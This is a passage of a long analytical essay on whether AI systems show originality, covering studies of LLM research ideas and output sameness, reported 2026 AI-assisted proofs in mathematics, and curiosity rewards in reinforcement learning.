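Two studies from 2026 test newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea. Connecting separate lines of work was the main aim of 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas.

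This fits the complaint that models only combine what they have read, which is the most basic of Boden's types of creativity. But the models, unlike the human authors, were instructed to look for gaps across the papers, which encouraged them to connect the papers. The models' ideas were not necessarily vague, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 and the human papers 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle to progress.

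Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested research taste more directly in *IdeaTaste*. They gave agents the literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the new papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents found the same problems as people much more often than the same methods for solving them. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely helped.

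To test whether failing to match human papers was a sign of originality, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers assess 96 machine proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored close to the papers for presentation, at 58 against 62.5, but far lower for expected success, at 50 against 71. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, trailing by 26 points for expected success. Human papers that matched no proposal did slightly better than the other human papers. So the machines' ideas, unlike people's, were less promising when they were unusual.

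The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines. The humans had already carried out their ideas and decided they were worth publishing, while nobody had tried the proposals. Reviewers also attributed 86% of the proposals and 39% of the human papers to a machine, which may have affected their scores. Most of the models were small or cheap, and much less capable than the best available in 2026. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though not on feasibility or expected success. With only 16 proposals from each model, that result is suggestive at best.

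Still, the follow-up by Si and colleagues and this review both found that the ideas were weakest on whether they would work. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers had similar trouble telling which ideas would work.

### Good answers that are all alike

Machines can also produce ideas that are good individually but offer little variety overall. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some writers of short stories received ideas from a language model. Readers found their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were more alike than those by people who worked alone.

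A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a brick has 200 possible uses, and judges would give 180 of them 4 out of 10 for originality and the other 20 a 9. A hundred people each suggest one use, with all 200 equally likely, and their average score is about 4.5. A model's answer is always picked at random from the same ten uses, each worth a 6. Every answer from the model scores higher than the human average.

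After a hundred answers, however, the model has offered ten different uses. The people have offered about 79, because 200 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) ≈ 79, and about eight of those would score a 9. The model is the better choice for someone who needs one decent idea, but the hundred people are better for finding an excellent one, and asking the model a thousand more times would not help.

Real models do repeat themselves like this. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's ten-word lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Si and colleagues' agent generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but only about 200 per topic were distinct.

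Using several models may not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each prompt from every model. They measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto word for word.

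Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a style, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Metaphors of time as a river and as a thief can easily have a similarity of 0.7. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. But Jiang and colleagues had found two to three times as many pairs above that level, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river.

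People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a hundred people might do much the same. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but did not use them because they suspected that most had come from language models. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests. They found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured.

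Answers from different companies' models may be becoming more alike. Patel and colleagues compared such answers across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the oldest models to less than 0.40 among the newest. On everyday prompts it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. They treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so part of the larger fall could come from models adopting the same format.

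This sameness doesn't clearly count against machine intelligence. Comparing a hundred answers from one model with answers from a hundred people favors the people, who have lived a hundred different lives. A fairer test would be to ask one person the same question a hundred times, erasing their memory after each answer, and that person might well keep saying "river" too. A skilled novelist also needs only one good plot at a time. Sameness matters more if a few models replace the researchers in a whole scientific field, where progress depends on people trying different things.

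### Why models repeat themselves, and what helps

Predicting text should not by itself make a model repetitive, because a model that predicts well gives rare continuations a probability that matches how often they occur. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on examples can produce output that is too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, and that further training on examples can correct both faults.

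Training on people's approval seems to cause more of the loss of variety. Developers pay people to choose between answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones they chose. People tend to prefer familiar-sounding text even when both answers are equally correct, so the model learns to be typical. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu showing that training on examples preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After the preference stage, all the answers meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test. That test consists of factual questions, though, so matching answers don't show a lack of creativity. Particular stories in the training data can also make a model repeat itself. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers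 had used after the text-prediction stage.

Training on reward has a similar effect even when nobody prefers the familiar. If one metaphor scores 8.0 and ten others score 7.9, a model gets the highest average reward by giving the first one every time. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how training for expected reward alone gradually concentrates a model on a few high-scoring answers and suppresses others that are just as valid.

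The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new prompts with 15 models and 12 topics. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, a measure of how many independent ways the answers varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Most of the new variety may therefore have been in the wording of the answers. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) notes a similar result from Wenger and Kenett, whose prompts for more creativity raised variety slightly but not to the human level.

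Another method, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several answers and the probability of each, then pick one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it because it draws out answers that a model would rarely give if asked for only one. Changing how a model picks each word has increased variety less. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8 when words were picked with a method meant to increase variety.

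Developers can also reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies each answer's score for quality by a score for how much it differs in meaning from the model's other answers. An answer that scores 8 for quality and 0.1 for difference earns 0.8, while a slightly worse but unusual answer that scores 7 and 0.9 earns 6.3. The paper reports that this kept the original model's variety and improved its results in creative writing and competition mathematics. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes training a model on a wide range of fiction before rewarding it for variety.

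Assigning topics may work best for making research ideas more varied. When Zhong and colleagues told a model called K2 Horizon only which field to work in, its proposals on machine-learning systems scored 49 out of 100 for variety. When a program gave each agent a topic drawn from the existing literature, the score rose to 83, close to the human papers' 85. The gains in the other three fields ranged from 15 to 42 points, and no model fully reached the human level. But reviewers gave K2 Horizon's proposals only 48 for expected success, against 71 for the human papers, which suggests that variety is easier to improve than judgement.

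These findings bear mainly on the premise that present methods cannot give machines originality. If that means machines can only repeat what people have written, the trials by Si and colleagues count against it, because experts still rated the machine's ideas about as novel as other experts' ideas after seeing the results. The premise is more plausible if it means that present methods can't teach a machine which of its new ideas will work. None of the remedies for repetition teaches this. The experiments provide almost no evidence about creative curiosity, because in each of them somebody else chose the machine's field, topic or question.

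Whether developers can teach better judgement depends partly on how quickly they can find out which ideas work. In 2025, each trial took a researcher about a hundred hours, far too long for a training method that needs many thousands of results. Agents can now run hundreds of experiments in six days, so feedback is becoming much faster in fields where a computer can do the whole experiment. It will stay slow where someone has to grow cells, build a machine or wait for readers to decide whether a novel is good.

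## Machine discoveries in mathematics and science

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so feedback is faster and more reliable in mathematics than in almost any other field. Machines have also made their most important discoveries in mathematics. Between May and November 2026, language models helped settle several famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results test originality better than creativity tests such as listing uses for a brick, because the models had no known answers to copy.

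### Generating and checking

Many machine discoveries come from a loop in which a generator proposes candidates, a checker scores them, and the best ones become the starting material for the next round. The loop can work even if the generator is wrong almost every time. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts. With a checker that never makes a mistake, a million attempts give a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof, and three million give 95%. But if the checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, a million attempts also leave about a thousand accepted bad proofs, and someone has to read through them to find any correct one.

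In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Commentators at first suspected that its move 37 in the second game was a mistake. One part of AlphaGo, trained on human games to predict which moves people would play, gave this move about a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Another part estimated who would win from each position, and the search that combined the two rated the move highly. AlphaGo won the game. A program that learns from human games which moves to consider can therefore find one that hardly any person would choose, as long as it also scores moves by something other than how likely people are to play them.

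DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the loop to mathematics. One of its problems extends the card game *Set*, in which every card has four features, such as colour, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a set if each feature is the same on all three or different on all three. Players can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without a set among them. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest previously known collection without a set had 496. FunSearch had a language model write short programs that build such collections, ran each program, and put the best ones in the next prompt with a request to improve on them. It found a collection of 512.

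Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), improves longer programs in the same way. Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the school method. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. DeepMind gave it more than 50 open problems, and it beat the best known answer on about a fifth of them.

People chose these problems and wrote the checkers. The scores could also rise a little at a time, so they measured the loop's progress. Proofs are harder to find this way because an argument that is nearly right may still prove nothing.

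Research mathematics also had no easy way to check proofs until recently. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician can write out every step of an argument so that a computer can check it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls how tedious writing out these steps was for people, but language models can now do it in hours. Someone still has to make sure that the statement being proved is the one mathematicians care about. Lean can check each finished step, but not whether the steps lead anywhere useful.

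### Navier–Stokes

AI companies have exaggerated mathematical results before. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions unknown to the owner of a website about the problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a real result. One of its models had settled Erdős's question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the wave of discoveries from that announcement.

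The Navier–Stokes equations use Newton's second law to describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a \$1 million prize. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published an example in which the fluid does reach infinite speed. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and it forms a vortex that spins faster and faster as it shrinks.

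According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid's speed always stays finite and others to find an example where it doesn't. About 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without friction. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and gave them the new solution. Later they used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra wrote it out in Lean in another 17 hours. So people helped choose which candidates seeded the next round, which is the part of the loop that Lean can't do.

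The approach also came from people. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built solutions from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together reach infinite speed. The outside force in their solutions was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, and the agents seem to have found a way to make it smooth. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. That is fair to them, but the last step can still be original. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the first prize problem to be solved, by completing a programme that Richard Hamilton had started, and his work is still considered original.

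Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic may also have contributed unintentionally. They had been working on closely related problems with several AI models, including OpenAI's. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI concentrated on outside forces only after hearing about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

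Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a claimed proof of a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team has checked it and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate the proof needs.

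### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a result OpenAI thought worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

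Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he ran all the Lean files and found them internally consistent, but he did not understand the mathematics and so could not say whether each file proves the result stated in its manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects serious mistakes in some of those without a Lean proof. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI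 consulted has not endorsed the results.

Many of the manuscripts are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked one of OpenAI's public models about a high-profile result, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination. If the result is correct, the public model was wrong about good work by another model, and AI reviewers' verdicts may be unreliable for training machines.

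### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are below any number x. The error in that estimate depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Its important zeros are complex numbers, which have two parts. If the first, called the real part, is never more than θ, the error is at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part is always exactly 1/2, which would make the error as small as it can be. For x = 10⁴⁰, the error would then be at most around 10²⁰.

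Machines approached the problem in three steps. In August 2026, after 650 failed ideas, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros have a real part of 1/2. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, told Scientific American that he saw no way to prove the full hypothesis with such methods. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts contained a proof of a "quasi-Riemann" result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This still allows an error of about 10³⁵ for x = 10⁴⁰, but nobody had proved any fixed limit below 1 before. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through this proof, unlike the proofs of other recent AI results.

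Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had earlier written it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland checked the proof separately and found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

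The Clay institute has not yet accepted the proof as a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided how these rules apply to a proof that relied so heavily on AI. The delay is no reason to doubt the result, since it could be wrong only if so many separate programs shared the same undetected fault.

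Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him after he had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, some of which he is not yet expert enough to explain. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is strong evidence that a machine can have important new ideas within a direction an expert has picked, but weaker evidence about what a machine can do alone.

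It is unclear how new those ideas are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that the quasi-Riemann proof puts together many ideas that people had toyed with but not combined. In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, and it was enough to prove something Keating had never expected to see in his lifetime. His first impression is that the proof of the full hypothesis is completely different. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between fields that nobody had linked. Experts have only begun to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code, so nobody can yet say which of these the proof contains.

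De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that such a result is a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. Deutsch could add that a certificate without an explanation is not the kind of knowledge he means. The objection somewhat weakens the case for machine intelligence, because skilled mathematicians also explain their work, and the machines' explanations have been poor. It does less to weaken the claim that the work is original. The machine still had to find an argument that works, whether or not anyone can yet follow it, and the experts who worked through the quasi-Riemann proof found real mathematics in it.

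People might have settled the question without machines. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral supervisor, told reporters that the draft takes a completely different approach and has no major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Other mathematicians are still checking it.

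### The forecast of 2054

According to Todd, the median date in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey. If the chance were the same every year, an even chance within 30 years would mean only about a 4.5% chance within two.

AI researchers know little about research mathematics, but that can't be the whole explanation. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently guessed 2050 as the date of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another prize problem by the end of 2026.

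Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insights. Many sceptics make the same distinction when they dismiss benchmarks. In mathematics the gap was small, since the FrontierMath score reached 94% in the same month as the Navier–Stokes announcement. This is a good reason to give benchmark trends more weight in other fields where machines can check new work as reliably as existing work.

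Machine success in mathematics is a weaker reason to expect rapid progress everywhere. The same survey put HLMI at 2042, so its respondents expected machines to outdo workers at every task about twelve years before solving a famous open problem. That order is possible, because hardly any mathematician ever solves one. Instead, machines solved famous problems while they still could not do most office jobs from start to finish. How difficult a task is for people seems to be a poor guide to when machines will learn it. Sceptics therefore can't assume that abilities people find rare and impressive will come last. A system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding, as Understanding AI observes, so optimists can't assume that it would soon manage everything easier.

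### Who chose the questions

The table shows who chose the question for each recent result, who recognised its importance, and how far anyone had checked it by early December 2026.

| Result | Who chose the question | Who saw that it mattered | How far checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros (August) | Anthropic staff asked about the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude answered a different question | Claude, then two of Anthropic's mathematicians | Lean proof, made within Anthropic |
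| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The Clay institute, then OpenAI staff | Mathematicians, decades earlier | Lean proof; mathematicians think it correct |
| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI or possibly its model | OpenAI, which picked what to publish | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results; three manuscripts withdrawn |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, then Alpöge | Mathematicians, since the nineteenth century | Lean proof, certified by outsiders |
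| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Mathematicians, decades earlier | Claimed only |
| Enzyme system (September) | Possibly a Copenhagen research group | Disputed | No cheap checker |

People chose the two most famous problems long ago and already knew that the answers would matter. Riemann contributed a conjecture rather than a proof. As Claude recounts in the August paper on zeta zeros, he made it in an eight-page memoir about counting primes, called it very likely, and moved on because he didn't need a proof for his immediate purpose. Machines have now proved the conjecture, but that doesn't show they could have come up with it.

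However, a hard proof does require many smaller choices about which questions to pursue. The agents had to decide which intermediate results to try and which to abandon, and nobody had told them which ones would lead to a proof. This took much more judgement than the agents of Kirgis and colleagues showed in their two rejected papers. But the value of an intermediate result depends on whether it helps solve the main problem. Lean can confirm that the main problem has been solved, but there is no comparable way to confirm that it was worth choosing.

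Claude's August result is a partial exception. It was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis, according to Anthropic, and Claude itself proposed writing it up as a paper and having a human number theorist check it. Claude thus recognized the value of a result it had not been asked for, which is, on a small scale, what researchers do when an experiment produces something unexpected. But the importance of this result was not hard to see, because the zeros of the zeta function are among the most studied objects in mathematics.

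The October manuscripts may contain better examples. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model poses problems for itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. The company also has not published its prompts or the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. With those records, outsiders could see whether the model chose good questions or people picked the few good ones from a long list.

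Credit is even harder to assign in the laboratory sciences. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A claim about an enzyme has to be checked in the laboratory, and no experiment could show who had the idea. If the group is right, people chose the question and supplied much of the insight, so the case is poor evidence of a machine's originality even if the biology is correct.

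### Hassabis's test

Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that would avoid disputes about credit. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not have got the answer from its training data.

A machine limited to the physics of 1911 could have checked theories of gravity against Mercury's orbit. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and the shift was about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's finished theory gave the right figure, but the astronomer Asaph Hall had shown in 1894 that a much worse idea also gave it, namely that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. A generate-and-check loop that scored theories only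 on Mercury would have accepted Hall's adjustment and stopped. To pass the test, a machine would have to identify why Einstein's theory is better without the measurements of bending starlight that later persuaded most physicists.

Whether a pass would also show creative curiosity depends on the prompt. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and argued that gravity bends light. A system that had read those papers would have his question already. If someone told it to find a better theory of gravity, it would be in much the same position as Claude with the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that read everything printed before 1911 and chose gravity as the problem to work on without being told to would have done much more.

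A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train the best models. To study how people of the time thought, researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models with four billion parameters on historical text, in one case only up to 1913. They used about 80 billion pieces of text, less than a hundredth of what large modern models learn from. A model that small would probably fail at ordinary physics problems too, so its failure to find general relativity would not be evidence that it lacked originality in particular. Developers could instead train a large model on artificial text generated from the old sources, but they would have to make sure that the text contained no modern physics.

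## How curiosity is built into machines and where it fails

A machine that read the physics of 1911 and chose to work on gravity would need something to make it prefer that question to others. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for this. The reward usually comes from outside the system, like the points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one the system gives itself for novelty or learning, regardless of whether it succeeds at an outside task. Engineers often add the two rewards and train the system on the total.

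Researchers wanted intrinsic rewards because a learner that begins by acting at random can improve only when it happens to earn a reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the video game in one of Metaculus' tests, even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. A player who presses buttons at random picks up the first key only once in a few hundred thousand steps.

### Rewards for surprise and novelty

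Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict what its own actions would lead to:

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖².

The features are a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from the game's picture. The double bars measure how far apart two such lists are, and η sets the size of the reward. As the agent gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the reward shrinks, so it gets more reward by going somewhere else. With no other reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It then explored later levels much faster than an agent starting from scratch.

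An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels can get stuck watching something that stays unpredictable however long it watches. For example, each of a screen's 100 pixels might turn black (0) or white (1) at random in every frame. The best guess for each pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 per pixel, or 25 per frame, even after a million frames. The error for a checkerboard that swaps its colours in every frame also starts at 25, but it falls to 0 once the agent has learned the pattern. The agent would soon leave the checkerboard and watch the noise for ever, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem.

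Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid this problem through their choice of features. They trained the network that extracts the features to infer which action the agent had taken between two successive images. Leaves moving in a breeze don't help with that task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

But randomness can also affect the agent's own moves. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar reward in a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeats the player's last move. The agent kept stepping back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict which side of the boundary it would land on. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity reward averaged 2,497.

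Their own method rewards unfamiliarity instead of surprise. The simplest reward of this kind counts how often the agent has been in a situation and pays 1/√n on the nth visit, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Counting doesn't work when hardly any picture ever repeats exactly. Burda and colleagues therefore used two neural networks. One has random parameters that never change, and it turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x). The other learns to give the same output, but trains only on pictures the agent has seen. The reward is the difference between them:

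reward = ‖learned output for x − f(x)‖².

The agent's reward is the error its neural network makes when predicting f(x) from a picture x. A neural network usually makes larger errors on inputs unlike its training examples, so the reward is high in new places and falls in familiar ones. The same picture always has the same f(x), so the agent isn't trying to predict something random.

This agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for the average person. One agent that received no points still found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24, but the runs took about 1.6 billion frames, or about 7,400 hours at the game's normal speed. Metaculus' test allows less than 100 hours. The method also failed at *Pitfall!*, where the agent scored −3 and people average 6,464 points.

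Unfamiliar experiences are not always instructive. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. They stay rare because they often kill the player, but after many jumps the agent has little left to learn from another.

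### Rewards for learning

A better reward would pay for what the agent learns. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, developed a proposal he had first published in the early 1990s. The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and continually looks for a shorter way to store it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

reward = C(old method, record) − C(new method, record).

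C is the number of bits needed to store the record, and both methods have to store the same record. Finding a pattern reduces that number, so the reward measures learning.

The table shows both kinds of reward for 1,000 frames on the 100-pixel screen. The figures are based on three assumptions: the agent already knows how a blank screen behaves, it starts by storing one bit per pixel in the other two cases, and the checkerboard's rule and first frame take 200 bits.

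| On the screen | Error per frame, before and after learning | Bits needed, before and after learning | Reward for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar blank screen | 0, then 0 | A few, then a few | 0 |
| Alternating checkerboard | 25, then 0 | 100,000, then 200 | 99,800 |
| Random noise | 25, then 25 | 100,000, then 100,000 | 0 |

The checkerboard pays well until the agent has learned the pattern, then pays nothing. Noise never pays, because there is no pattern to find.

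Schmidhuber thinks scientific discoveries are large savings of this kind. Newton's law of gravity is short, and it lets someone store observations of countless falling objects in far fewer bits. A good theory can also earn more reward than a bad one, if the record is broad enough. Hall's adjustment to Newton's law would earn about as much reward as general relativity on Mercury's orbit alone, since changing one exponent takes very few bits. But the adjustment doesn't fit the motion of the Moon, so it would do worse on a record that included both.

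Learning progress is much harder to measure than surprise. The agent has to compare its old and new methods by running both over the whole record, and by the time it finishes, it may have trouble telling which of its actions led to the progress. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do this in 2017. Random networks became popular partly because they need little computation.

A deeper problem with building a scientist this way is that Schmidhuber's agent stops exploring anything that it can't compress and doesn't expect to learn to compress. This is the right response to noise, but a very hard problem looks the same as noise until somebody makes progress on it. An agent that spent a year on the Riemann hypothesis without finding any new pattern would earn no more reward than if it had spent the year watching noise on the television.

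### Dropping the goal

Curiosity can also help a system reach a goal that it would miss by aiming at it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2011) showed this using simulated robots in a maze. The goal was behind a wall near the start, so heading straight for it led into dead ends, and a robot had to begin by moving away from the goal to reach it.

Their program evolved the robots' controllers. It kept the best ones, made slightly altered copies and repeated the process. In some runs, the best robots were those that finished nearest the goal. In others, the program ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. It measured novelty as

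novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k,

where d₁ to d_k are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and selecting for novelty solved it in 39. A robot stuck in a dead end next to the goal has an excellent score for closeness, and almost every small change makes it worse. For novelty, a second robot in the same dead end is worth very little.

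This worked partly because the maze was small and closed. Once robots have stopped in all the easy places, only the hard ones are new. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could always be novel by wandering further away, and novelty search nearly always failed too. Research is more like the open maze, because there are always new questions that aren't worth asking.

A system can also invent its own tasks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built one called POET, which creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It alters existing courses at random, keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers, and regularly tries walkers from one course on another. Some walkers learned to cross very difficult courses that new walkers could not learn to cross by training on them directly. Easier courses had prepared the successful walkers,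 though nobody had planned the order.

POET could only change features such as the size of gaps and stumps, but later systems have much more freedom. In OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor, Zhang and colleagues (2024), language models write the program for each new task and judge whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. This is a sensible way to limit an otherwise unbounded search, but the system's standard for what is interesting comes from human writing. The standard also covers only what is worth learning for a simulated robot, which is far easier to judge than whether a scientific question is worth ten years' work.

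### Exploration and questions in language models

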